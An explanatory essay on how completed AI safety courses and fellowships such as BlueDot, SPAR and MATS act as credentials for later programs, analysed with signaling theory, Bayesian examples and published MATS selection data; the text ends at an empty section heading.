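# Completed AI safety courses and fellowships as credentials for the next program

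## The programs and the order in which people take them

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It covers both technical research on the systems and governance, meaning work on the laws, policies and institutions around them. Much of the training for newcomers happens outside universities, in short programs that nonprofits and AI companies run. Many people take several of these programs in a row before their first job in the field.

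Finishing one program helps an applicant enter the next. Selectors (the mentors, program staff, funders and employers who choose among applicants) have limited time for each application, and they can quickly check whether someone has completed a program. A completed program becomes a credential when selectors treat it as a signal, meaning an observable fact that changes their estimate of the applicant's ability or motivation. There can also be credential inflation, in which people need more or higher credentials for a place or a job even though the work is no more demanding than before.

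### Four kinds of program, and the jobs after them

The usual first step is an entry course, a short and mostly online course or reading group with a low bar for admission. BlueDot Impact has trained about 12,000 people since 2022, and other programs recommend it in their rejection letters more often than any other organization. Most of its participants begin with *AGI Strategy*, a free introduction to where artificial general intelligence might lead and what people could do about it. The course takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. For each unit, participants spend about three hours reading and writing, then join about eight others on a two-hour video call with a facilitator. At the end they get a digital certificate they can show employers. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* takes 30 hours in the same format and assumes a basic grasp of how developers train language models.

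Admission to entry courses is not automatic. BlueDot rejects more than half of all applications, according to *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?*, which was written when the community had about 8,000 members. BlueDot has turned away people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word answers, and has accepted people with modest titles who were already writing, building things or applying for roles.

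A bootcamp is an intensive taught program of one to five weeks. ML4Good runs eight-day residential camps for about 20 people, with a technical track and a governance and strategy track. Tuition, food and lodging are free, and participants normally pay for their own travel. ARENA is longer and more demanding. Its 2026 summer round took five full-time weeks in London. The curriculum moves from the basics of deep learning to the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) and then to mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what happens inside a trained network). ARENA also puts its materials online, so a person can know the curriculum without having attended.

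Part-time research programs come next in difficulty. Participants work remotely, usually unpaid, on a project under a mentor. The largest program is SPAR, whose Spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months, then present their results at an online Demo Day attended by safety organizations. Most projects lead to a paper or preprint that mentees co-author. SPAR does not require earlier research experience. AI Safety Camp is another part-time program. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 guide for applicants, describes it as the oldest and most established, and as harder to enter than SPAR.

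SPAR applicants apply to individual projects and each mentor decides separately, so the program has no single acceptance rate. SPAR's *Advice for applying* gives the Fall 2025 figures for getting into at least one project: 13% for people who applied to one or two, 20% for three to five, and 33% for six to ten. Some of that increase may come from differences between people who apply to many projects and people who apply to few. The choice of project also matters, since the most popular one drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five.

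Mentored fellowships are full-time, paid research placements under a senior researcher, and typically last about three months. The best documented, MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), offers its Winter 2027 cohort 12 weeks in Berkeley or London at $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. It divides its places into tracks, which are broad research areas, and each track into streams. A stream is one mentor, or a group of mentors with a shared agenda, who review and rank their own applicants. LASR Labs fellows instead form teams of three or four, and each team writes and submits a paper. The program lasts 13 weeks in London and provides a £15,000 stipend.

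Anthropic and OpenAI both run fellowships. The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months, and fellows choose from projects that Anthropic's researchers propose. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Over 65% of them have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to full-time safety jobs at Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Safety Fellowship in April as a pilot running from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. It offers a stipend, computing support and an optional desk in Berkeley. Fellows have to produce something substantial, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset, and they get no access to OpenAI's internal systems.

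These fellowships accept few applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 2,203 applications and 126 offers for Summer 2026, or 5.7%. Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship, says it typically accepts around 3% of applicants and similar programs accept between 1% and 5%. For the Anthropic Fellows Program, the roadmap reports 32 participants from more than 2,000 applications in Fall 2025, or at most 1.6%. OpenAI's announcement gives no acceptance rate because OpenAI published it before choosing anyone.

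After the fellowships, the next step is a job on a safety team at an AI company, in a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, or at a nonprofit such as Apollo Research or Redwood Research. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field, and LASR Labs reports 90% for its earlier cohorts. Each program compiled its own figure. Both admit people who already had good prospects, so the percentages don't show how many alumni would have found such work anyway.

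### Two published orderings

The roadmap is for readers who want full-time jobs as technical safety researchers, and it arranges the programs in four levels. Level 1 consists of BlueDot's courses. Level 2 is for building skills, chiefly at ARENA, with ML4Good and short research hackathons as alternatives. Level 3 consists of part-time, unpaid, online programs, in which participants aim for a first strong research result, preferably a paper at a leading machine learning conference. According to the roadmap, this will probably take several such programs in a row. Level 4 consists of full-time paid fellowships, which the roadmap regards as effectively research jobs. It estimates their acceptance rates at 3% to 10% and reports, on anecdotal evidence, that the median person admitted already has a first-author paper at a main conference or something equivalent.

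According to the roadmap, the people who work through these levels are either scientists from other fields who know how to do research but have little coding experience, or software engineers who have never done research. Anyone who can already do research and code, such as a machine learning researcher with several publications, should skip the lower levels and apply straight to the top fellowships or to jobs.

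The other ordering is a "readiness grid" that an applicant drew up in 2026. It sorts programs by stage, from 0 to 3, and by track (technical research, policy and governance, or generalist work such as operations and communications). Stage 0 is anything a person can start this week without permission, such as self-study or a hackathon. Stage 1 covers foundations, stage 2 a first mentored project, and stage 3 the most competitive programs. Sorting by track helps because some rejected applicants were ready enough but had applied in the wrong track.

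For technical programs the two schemes compare as follows.

| Program | Roadmap level | Grid stage |
|---|---|---|
| Apart Research hackathons | 2 | 0 |
| BlueDot courses | 1 | 1 |
| ML4Good | 2 | 1 |
| ARENA | 2 | 2 |
| SPAR, AI Safety Camp | 3 | 2 |
| MATS, Anthropic Fellows, OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 4 | 3 |

The grid and the roadmap agree about the bottom and top levels but differ on the middle. The grid's stage 2 groups ARENA, a taught course, with SPAR, a part-time research program, and with full-time fellowships such as LASR Labs and ERA. A commenter objected that SPAR and AI Safety Camp should not be grouped with ERA, and proposed splitting the programs into part-time unpaid ones, full-time paid ones and a small elite above those. The roadmap similarly draws its main line between unpaid part-time work and paid full-time work, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to give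 up a salary.

Acceptance rates do not settle the matter, because they fit neither the grid nor the commenter's tiers neatly. The grid puts Pivotal in stage 2 and MATS in stage 3, although Pivotal takes about 3% of applicants and MATS took 5.7%. It also puts MATS's policy track one stage below its technical work, but 17 of the 445 people who selected the policy and strategy track for Summer 2026 received an offer (3.8%), against 107 of 1,683 (6.4%) for the empirical track. Applicants could select several tracks, so some of those 17 may have received their offer through another one. A low rate shows that many people applied for each place, but it is weak evidence of how strong the successful applicants were, which is closer to what both orderings are meant to reflect.

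Both schemes reflect their authors' judgment. The roadmap is explicitly approximate, and the grid's author used the AI model Claude to find programs for it and conceded that anyone could dispute a given placement. The programs themselves set few formal prerequisites. MATS describes earlier AI safety experience as "helpful but not required". Anthropic does not require a PhD, a machine learning background or published papers, and OpenAI ranks research ability, technical judgment and execution above specific credentials. BlueDot strongly recommends AGI Strategy before its technical course but does not require it. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, a 25-hour guided project, comes closest to requiring an earlier course. It gives priority to graduates of the technical course, but applicants can show equivalent knowledge instead.

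Some people skip the lower levels. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* describes how a mathematics and computer science graduate entered MATS in Autumn 2026 with no machine learning or AI safety work on their résumé. Eight of the nine streams they applied to rejected them, as did the OpenAI Safety Fellowship and Astra, another fellowship. The ninth stream, with OpenAI's safety team, accepted them after a 25-minute interview. The applicant had three research papers in other subjects, one of them with a well-known mathematician, and an internship at a large software company. These credentials took the place of the bootcamp and part-time program that other people rely on.

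### The governance route

People heading for policy work follow a similar sequence but take different programs. They can start with BlueDot's *Frontier AI Governance*, which requires neither an earlier course nor a technical background, and then attend ML4Good's governance and strategy track. SPAR also has policy projects. It advises technical applicants to complete the ARENA curriculum, but advises policy applicants to collect strong writing samples, which can be a class paper on AI policy or a blog.

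GovAI, an AI governance research organization, runs seasonal fellowships, which are in stage 2 of the grid. Fellows in its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* work on projects outside traditional research. Past projects include organizing an event, planning communications for a new safety organization and writing memos for live policy debates. Alumni have moved on to AI companies, think tanks and universities. MATS also admits governance fellows, and looks for policy professionals who write well, know how government works and understand enough of the technology. Governance applicants skip the standardized coding and research tests that MATS sets for empirical applicants and go straight to choosing streams.

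The top of this route differs from the top of the technical one. Several programs that the grid lists there, such as the Horizon fellowship and TechCongress, place people in temporary policy jobs in Washington, so fellows leave with government experience more than with a paper.

### One applicant, from first course to job offer

Ines is an invented applicant, a software engineer in Lisbon with six years of experience and no research experience. She first applies for BlueDot's AGI Strategy course. BlueDot wants a specific reason for taking the course now and a more definite plan than "apply for fellowships", a phrase it sees in dozens of applications every round. She studies in the evenings and earns her certificate after five weeks. She then takes Technical AI Safety, followed by the Project Sprint, which is meant for people who are already comfortable with code. In the sprint, she reproduces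 a published test of a language model and gets an hour of group feedback from an expert each week. She finishes with a public write-up under her own name, which lets strangers judge her work directly in a way a certificate doesn't.

ML4Good looks for people who have taken a first step into the field, and gives the BlueDot courses as an example. Ines spends eight days of her annual leave at a camp in France and pays for the flight. She cannot leave her job for the five weeks ARENA takes, so she works through its online materials at home with a study group. This is worth doing because many mentors expect people to know the material, whether or not they say so.

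When SPAR opens, she applies to six projects that need her engineering skills. Each application has general questions and questions from the mentor, who wants to see why her proposed experiment would work. One mentor takes her. She works on the project unpaid for 15 hours a week alongside her job, and after three months the team finishes a preprint. The mentor can also write her a reference letter. If the mentor has compared many candidates and the next selector knows the mentor's standards, the letter will be a calibrated reference, which is more useful than praise from someone whose standards the selector doesn't know.

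Next she applies to MATS. In the first stage, she describes her background, writes two long answers, takes a 20-minute reasoning test and names two referees. In the second, she completes a coding assessment of three to five hours and a test of research taste, which is her sense of which questions and follow-up experiments are worth the time. Then she applies to particular streams and ranks them. Mentors interview and rank her, and a matching process uses both sets of rankings to decide offers. She gets one and resigns from her job. Over 12 weeks she receives $19,200, free housing and enough computing power to run real experiments. Afterwards she applies for the extension phase, and MATS accepts roughly 80% of the fellows who apply.

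During the extension she completes a first-author paper, and a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behavior offers her a job. Her application included the paper, her mentor's reference and "MATS" on her résumé. The roadmap gives research output much more weight than résumé lines, so by that standard the paper counted for more than the program's name.

Ines has been lucky to get into both SPAR and MATS on her first attempt. At the average acceptance rates for her group at SPAR and for all applicants at MATS, the chance of that is about one in fifty. Her real odds are probably better, since a good SPAR project makes her a stronger than average MATS applicant. Most people in her position would still get some rejections and apply again, which is one reason the roadmap puts the median move into the field at a year or more. MATS does not hold an earlier application against anyone, and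 it routinely admits people who have applied many times.

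## What a completed program tells the next selector

When Ines applies for her job, a selector can learn several things from the one line about MATS on her résumé. MATS chose her from a large pool, and she finished the program. She presumably learned something, she wrote a paper that anyone can read, and a senior researcher watched her work for months and can vouch for her. Other candidates may have only some of this evidence. Someone who studies ARENA's materials at home has no admission decision to point to, and a fellow can finish a program without writing a paper.

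The table gives a rough idea of what each kind of program supplies.

| Program | Admission | Finishing | Learning | Work to read | Someone who can vouch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry course | Low bar | 25 to 30 hours of reading and discussion | Concepts and vocabulary | Little, unless a project follows | A facilitator, slightly |
| Bootcamp | Higher bar, above all at ARENA | One to five intensive weeks | Machine learning, or governance | Mostly exercises | Teaching staff |
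| Part-time research program | One mentor's choice | About three months of spare time | How to carry out a project | Often a co-authored preprint | A mentor, part-time |
| Mentored fellowship | Highest bar | About three months full-time | Research practice | Usually a paper | A senior researcher |

A selector learns little from the fact that an applicant finished a program. The online *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*, for example, gives a certificate to anyone who attends its first phase and submits something from their project. Two people with the same certificate may also have made very different impressions. BlueDot looks out for promising participants during its technical course and introduces them to hiring managers and fellowship leads. A selector learns more from such an introduction than from the certificate, which every graduate gets.

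A selector can judge written work directly or rely on a conference's decision to accept it. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* ranks a blog post or preprint below a paper at a machine learning conference, and a paper at a top conference highest. First authors get more credit than other authors, and main-conference papers more than workshop papers. Shared authorship limits what any of these can show about one person. A reader of a LASR Labs paper can see that the team did good research but not who had the idea or who fixed the code, which their supervisor knows.

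That is one reason selectors value people who have watched an applicant work. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and concluded that working with someone, or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, gives far richer evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. It found ordinary academic references weak evidence, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A calibrated reference avoids this problem because the selector knows how much weight to give the referee's praise.

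But some of the same interviewees thought three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Mentors also tend to form one overall impression. MATS asks them to rate fellows separately on qualities such as domain skill and research execution, but MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* attributes 60% to 80% of the variation to a single "overall quality" factor. Four high scores in a reference may therefore reflect little more than one judgment.

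First impressions can be wrong too. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* cites a senior researcher who compared his early and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average hardly changed on a ten-point scale, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, so many ratings moved by a point or more. He had first rated the two strongest performers "somewhat above average" and "below average".

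### Human capital and signaling

Economists have two main explanations for why people with more education earn more, and both apply to AI safety programs. According to human capital theory, training makes people more productive. In *Investment in Human Capital*, Becker (1964) explains who pays for general training, which is useful to many employers besides the one providing it, such as the training a machinist gets in the army or a doctor gets at a hospital. Because other employers will compete for the trained worker, the worker's wage rises as much as their productivity, and the employer who provided the training gets nothing back. A profit-seeking employer will therefore provide general training only if the trainee bears the cost. The starting wage is then W = MP − C, where MP is what the trainee could have produced without spending time on training and C is the full cost of the training.

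Most AI safety training is general in this sense, and participants bear part of the cost. SPAR mentees work unpaid, and an engineer who takes unpaid leave for ARENA loses five weeks' salary. At MATS, fellows receive a stipend and donors bear much of the cost. That fits Becker's theory well enough, because donors want skilled people in the field and benefit without having to employ them.

The other explanation is signaling. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed that education could raise wages even if it taught nothing useful. He used "signal" for an observable characteristic that people can change at some cost, such as education, and "index" for one they can't change, such as age. In his model, a signal works only if it costs able people less than others, counting time and mental effort as well as money. If it costs everyone the same, everyone facing the same rewards makes the same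 choice, and the employer learns nothing from it.

In Spence's example, workers in one group are worth 1 to an employer and workers in the other are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart before hiring. An amount y of education costs a worker in the first group y and a worker in the second y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else, so each worker gets either none or exactly y*. The less productive workers get no education if 1 > 2 − y*, or y* > 1. The more productive workers get y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1, or y* < 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, and the productivity the employer later observes confirms the rule.

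A requirement of 1.9 sorts people no better than one of 1.1 and only makes the able group spend more. Signaling can even leave everyone worse off. If the two groups were equal in size and there were no signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With a requirement of 1.5, the able workers keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 after costs and the others get 1.

Becker (1994) later replied in *Human Capital Revisited* to the view that schooling mostly works this way. He wrote that "Credentialism obviously exists", but thought it explained only a minor part of the link between schooling and earnings. He argued that employers want to know how people perform at work, and would learn far more about that, at lower cost, from six years in a job than from six more years of school. This objection is strong against an entry course, in which participants read and discuss, but much weaker against a mentored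 fellowship, where fellows spend months on the kind of research they would later do for an employer.

Nobody yet knows how much each explanation contributes in AI safety. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* describes an evaluation specialist's audit of 17 programs, none of which had published a comparison group or followed up the people it rejected. The specialist also cites a MATS survey in which 30% of alumni said they would have come without any stipend, a sign that many of them might have entered the field anyway.

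The audit proposes comparing people just above a program's admission cutoff with people just below it. This would show whether attending helps, but it wouldn't distinguish Becker's explanation from Spence's, because people just below the cutoff get neither the training nor the credential. A better way to distinguish them would be to compare ARENA graduates with equally able people who worked through the same material at home.

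### Does the signal cost able people less?

An entry course is a poor signal of ability under Spence's condition. The 25 hours of BlueDot's AGI Strategy are about as much of a burden for a strong future researcher as for anyone else. The burden depends more on people's circumstances, since a parent with a full-time job gives up more than a student on vacation. The course is a better signal of interest, because reading about AI risk for 25 hours is tedious for people who don't care about it. Spence noted that a characteristic can be a signal for some kinds of job and not for others.

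A certificate that is easy to get can also become a requirement that doesn't help selectors distinguish between applicants. Spence described a stable outcome in which employers assume that anyone without a credential is less productive and treat everyone who has it as average. If the credential is easy enough to get, everyone gets it and employers learn nothing from it, but anyone who skips it is at a disadvantage. ML4Good has not gone that far, since it accepts other first steps besides a BlueDot course. This can also happen to a course because it is good. Spence noted that if education is very productive for the effort and money it takes, everybody will invest in it and it may stop distinguishing between people.

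A fellowship that admits about 5% of applicants works differently, because most of the effort that matters as a signal goes into getting in. Fellows are paid to attend, and many weaker applicants would happily accept a place. Suppose that each application takes 20 hours, that strong applicants succeed 40% of the time and others 8%, and that attempts are independent. A strong applicant then needs 2.5 attempts on average, or 50 hours, and a weaker one needs 12.5 attempts, or 250 hours. The fellowship meets Spence's condition, but only because its selectors can partly tell the two groups apart. Preparation probably widens the gap, since an able researcher needs less time to produce a first-author paper.

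A credential can be weaker evidence of ability when the student paid for help earning it. Algoverse, which runs a free AI safety fellowship, also runs a separate research program that charges tuition. A commenter on the roadmap put the price at about $3,000 and the chance of a workshop paper at about 70%, and compared the program to the college admissions industry. Its founder answered that tuition pays for mentoring and computing, that poorer students can get aid, and that reviewers hold its papers to the same standard as any others. If they do, a paper from the program is still evidence of a sound result, but it is weaker evidence about the student, because paid help makes a paper easier to produce for people of every level of ability.

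### A thousand applicants

The value of an admission decision depends on how much more often a program admits strong applicants than others. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them are strong. The program admits 40 of the strong applicants (40%) and 72 of the other 900 (8%). Of the 112 people admitted, about 36% are strong, compared with 10% of all applicants.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, gives the same answer in fewer steps. The odds that an applicant is strong start at 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Strong applicants are five times as likely as others to get in, so admission multiplies the odds by five. The odds become 5 to 9, a probability of 36%.

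This calculation does not use the overall acceptance rate. The invented program admits 11% of its applicants. One that admitted 5% by lottery would look more selective, but its alumni would be no stronger than its applicants. An entry course that took 60% of strong applicants and 40% of the rest would, like BlueDot, turn down more than half of its applicants, but it would raise the share of strong people only from 10% to 14%. The result also depends on who applies. If 300 of the invented program's 1,000 applicants were strong and it made the same kinds of error, 68% of those admitted would be strong.

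Rejection is weaker evidence than admission. Of the 888 people the program turns away, 60 (7%) are strong, not far below the 10% in the whole pool. Those 60 are more than half of all strong applicants, so an employer who hires only alumni never considers them.

The 40% and 8% are invented, and no program has published its real figures. In an analysis of its own selection process, MATS (2026) compared fellows' applications with their mentors' later evaluations. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in three successive cohorts, though the analysis gives the overall figure as "at most ~25%", which is lower than two of these figures. Scores on a standardized coding test predicted admission but had roughly no correlation with mentors' later ratings. Only admitted applicants were evaluated, so these results probably understate how well applications predict performance across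 the whole pool. They do suggest that admission to MATS has partly reflected a test score that barely predicts research performance among fellows.

### Independent and copied judgments

Suppose the 112 people all apply to a second program with the same error rates. The information its decision adds depends on how the program makes that decision.

| How the second program decides | Strong people admitted | Others admitted | Share strong |
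|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each applicant independently | 16 | about 6 | 74% |
| Admits everyone the first program admitted | 40 | 72 | 36% |
| Copies for half of them, judges the other half | 28 | about 39 | 42% |

If the second program decides independently, acceptance multiplies the odds that an applicant is strong by five again, from 5:9 to 25:9. If it copies the first program's decision, the odds don't change, even though the applicant now has two programs on their résumé. Even copying half the time removes most of the information a second acceptance could have added, because many more weaker applicants get in through copying than through a real review.

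Copying can still make sense for the selector who does it. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) used "informational cascade" for a situation in which a person does best to follow those who chose earlier, regardless of their own information. The next observer learns nothing from that person's choice. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), reports that in theoretical models, cascades lead to inaccurate decisions and the resulting mass behavior is fragile.

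A shared judgment might be worth having if it were better than separate ones. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) presents a model of hiring in which each firm either uses a ranking from a common algorithm or makes its own, less accurate one. In the example here, a shared review would have to be much better to make up for losing the second independent review. If it admitted 80% of strong applicants and still 8% of the others, 53% of those admitted would be strong. With two independent reviews that each admit the original 40% of strong applicants, 74% of those who pass both are strong, but only 16 strong people get through instead of 80.

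Evidence from ordinary hiring shows that employers who share a screening system can end up rejecting the same people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million job applications that one vendor screened for 156 employers. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the vendor's algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce. In a simulation, every applicant won a recommendation from at least one of the vendor's models, so being unsuited to any job doesn't fully explain these rejections. Applicants would need to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. In an earlier study, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms, and the pattern of rejections very closely matched what independent decisions would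 produce.

AI safety programs can share information even though they don't all use one vendor. Selectors at two fellowships may read the same preprint and the same mentor's letter, and if the letter is too generous, it will mislead both. Their decisions are then less independent than they look, even if neither fellowship knows about the other, so the number of programs on a résumé is a poor guide to the number of separate judgments behind it. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that the number of kinds of safety experience an applicant listed barely predicted whether a stream ranked them.

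In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, a MATS fellow suggests that a program which rejects a promising applicant should write them a letter for other programs, so that reviewers don't repeat each other's work. The letter would describe the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, explain the rejection, attach their answers, and recommend fast-tracking them. The effect on the quality of evidence would depend on whether selectors read the answers and judged for themselves or saved time by copying the first program's judgment.

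### What MATS alumni say helped them

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked its alumni how the program had helped them. Of the 123 who responded, MATS analyzed 106.

| How MATS helped | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

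MATS wrote in its summary of these results that connections and a stronger résumé "dominate the list" and that alumni named skill less often. In its table, skill comes first, although its lead of two mentions over the résumé means very little. The summary is easier to defend if it is about groups of answers, because the résumé, connections and references together received 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skill. But the table contains 126 mentions from 106 people, so some alumni gave more than one answer, and the 75 mentions may come from far fewer than 75 people.

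Alumni chose whether to take part, and MATS warns that the sample leans heavily toward engaged and successful ones. They also had to guess what had helped them, since they can't see why an employer picked them. The categories overlap too, because a stronger résumé may mean the program's name or a paper they learned to write there.

An earlier MATS survey, in 2024, had similar results. Seventy-two alumni of the first four programs responded, 46% of those eligible. When asked how MATS had helped in hiring rounds, 49% credited better research or technical skills and 38% credited "legible career capital", meaning achievements that employers can easily recognize. Only 8% said that MATS had not contributed to their progress.

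## How much earlier programs count in fellowship admissions

MATS has published a detailed analysis of how it chose its Summer 2026 fellows. This is the best public evidence on how much earlier experience counts, because a program can check its own records, while alumni can only guess why a selector chose them. Programs' published rules are a useful starting point, since they show applicants what selectors are supposed to reward.

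### What the programs ask for

Like MATS, other programs admit people without AI safety experience. LASR Labs has no specific experience requirements, but it expects successful applicants to have some of the following: research experience in a relevant field, experience with language models, industry experience in research or machine learning, or a PhD. The list doesn't include AI safety programs, and past participants include chemists and physicists who had never worked on AI safety. ARENA looks for people who care about AI safety, code well in Python, know some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and can explain how the bootcamp would help them contribute. When Anthropic announced its first fellowship cohort, it called earlier exposure to safety research "valuable" but said it was "just as interested" in newcomers with exceptional technical ability.

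MATS is bluntest about credentials when describing its Residency, a separate program for longer projects that applicants plan themselves. It says it assesses the quality of people's work, "not the titles or credentials on your CV". But it also asks for a work sample and two referees, and an earlier program is one of the easier places to get both.

In its advice to applicants, MATS suggests SPAR and PIBBSS (another research program) for research experience, and ARENA or ML4Good for technical skills. It also says its strongest candidates have "credible references", among other things. BlueDot promotes its technical course partly as preparation for MATS, LASR Labs and other competitive fellowships. Yet MATS has told people who mainly want "an academic credential or resume signal" to reconsider applying. These positions are consistent if earlier programs matter for what people learn and produce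 in them. It is unclear from the published rules whether selectors also reward a program's name.

Programs rarely require an earlier course, and the requirements that exist are mild. For Winter 2023–24, MATS expected fellows to complete the AI Safety Fundamentals alignment course or a similar introductory course before they started. Applicants who hadn't taken one could do so after being accepted, so the course was preparation for the program more than a condition of admission. The closest current equivalent is BlueDot's Project Sprint, which gives priority to graduates of the technical course.

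The organizers of the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship said they were willing to accept people for their 2026 round who had never completed an AI safety program, and that one of their best earlier fellows had joined without having completed one. Their decision to mention this suggests they see such applicants as exceptions. They do expect people to know core ideas such as reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. An entry course is an obvious place to learn those ideas, but reading would work as well.

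### How MATS chose its Summer 2026 fellows

Until 2026, each MATS stream reviewed its own applicants. The Summer 2026 cohort (MATS 10.0) was the first with a central review, and its process differed slightly from the later one Ines went through.

In Stage 1, 2,203 people described their background and picked tracks. A language model screened out those clearly below a minimum standard, leaving 1,991. In Stage 2, a language model graded applications against rubrics. In Stage 3, the remaining 804 people applied to particular streams. According to MATS, streams showed some interest in 519 of them, for example by inviting them to an interview or a work test, and ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126 of those ranked and put the other 63 on a waitlist.

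MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* mostly analyzes what predicts whether an applicant is ranked, meaning that at least one stream put them on its list. It focuses on rankings rather than offers because cohort size limits the number of offers.

For the empirical track, by far the largest, MATS combined the Stage 2 grades into one central score:

central score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

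MATS based half of the technical grade on machine learning engineering, 30% on software engineering and 20% on mathematics. Its formula had no term for completed programs, but they could still affect the result because MATS multiplied the research grade by 1.0 if an applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area, and 0.60 if it was distant. If two applicants both got 3 out of 4 for everything, but one had directly relevant research experience and the other had distant experience, their central scores would be 3.0 and 2.4. A SPAR project on interpretability would presumably count as direct experience for an interpretability stream, while a thesis in fluid dynamics would not. The project could therefore raise an applicant's score by 0.6 points even if nobody gave weight to the name "SPAR".

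### Experience and the chance of a ranking

MATS uses a statistic called AUC ("area under the curve") to describe how well a measure predicts whether a stream will rank an applicant. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked scores higher on the measure than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked, counting a tie as half. A perfect measure has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has an AUC of 0.5.

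Suppose streams rank two applicants, who scored 5 and 3 on a test, and do not rank three others, who scored 4, 2 and 1. Pairing each ranked applicant with each unranked one gives six pairs. The ranked applicant has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 3 against 4), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Applicants reported on the application form which kinds of AI safety engagement they had, such as structured courses and research programs, and how long they had been involved. The table compares their answers with two other measures across all tracks.

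| Measure | Applicants | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds of engagement | 2,203 | 0.525 | 0.501–0.547 |
| Years of engagement | 1,235 | 0.597 | 0.549–0.646 |
| Agreement with MATS on the order of AI risks | 2,199 | 0.646 | 0.607–0.688 |
| Central score | 2,203 | 0.712 | 0.666–0.757 |

Among people who reached Stage 3 in the empirical track, the number of kinds of engagement also added nothing to the central score. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that including it changed the AUC by −0.002. Its own AUC in that group is low, but the exact value is unclear. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* gives 0.518, while MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* gives 0.572 for what should be the same 791 people. MATS's count of that group also varies, between 638 and 791.

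Years of engagement did a little better, but only 56% of applicants gave MATS a usable answer. The measure also counts three years of occasional reading the same as three years of full-time research.

Several things could explain why the count did so badly. It is crude, ranking someone with one serious research program below someone who has dabbled in three kinds of activity. Many applicants must also have the same count, and ties pull an AUC toward 0.5. A long list of programs may also partly reflect rejection. Someone whom fellowships keep turning down may take one program after another, while the mathematician who entered MATS in Autumn 2026 with no AI safety work on their résumé never needed to.

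The question about risks was more informative. Applicants ordered a set of AI risks, and MATS scored how closely they matched its own reference ordering. Streams ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth of scores and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. Much of this gap arose before mentors were involved, because low scorers seldom reached Stage 3. An entry course could plausibly teach people to answer such a question well, in which case it would help them even if nobody cared about the certificate. The question may also favor people who already agree with MATS.

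Applying again was a better sign than a varied list of activities. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that streams ranked 15.2% of the 567 people who had applied to MATS before and 6.2% of the 1,633 who hadn't. Among empirical applicants in Stage 3, the rates were 25.9% and 14.6%. MATS describes this as a much narrower gap, which is true of the ratio (1.8 instead of 2.4), but the difference grows from 9 to 11 percentage points. Some returning applicants had probably done another program in the meantime. Others may have understood the form better, and people with little chance may not have reapplied. MATS can't separate these explanations because the form asked only whether someone had applied before.

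### Referees at AI safety organizations

Knowing someone in the field mattered more. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 49 of the 250 applicants (19.6%) who named at least one referee at an AI safety organization, and 140 of the other 1,953 (7.2%).

Part of this gap comes from how MATS collected the data. It took references in Stage 2, and 412 people had no usable referee on record, often because they left the process early. Streams ranked only three of them. Excluding all 412 raises the comparison group's rate from 7.2% to 8.9%, but streams still ranked applicants with a safety referee more than twice as often. However, about three quarters of the people whom streams ranked had no safety referee.

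Mentors could read the references in Stage 3, so they may have responded to the praise, to the name of a referee they knew, or to the work that brought the applicant and referee together. If the first two explanations are right, this is the closest measure in the data of a calibrated reference's value. MATS sends referees a form with its own questions, which should make their answers easier to compare than ordinary letters.

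The finding is weaker evidence about completed programs than it seems, because an AI model sorted the referees by employer and the categories don't show how they knew the applicant. A SPAR mentor at Redwood Research and a former manager there would both count, while a SPAR mentor at a university would presumably go into an academic category. Having an academic referee in AI or machine learning was associated with a smaller advantage. Streams ranked 11.3% of the applicants who had one and 7.1% of those who didn't.

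### Applicants whom one mentor had already trained

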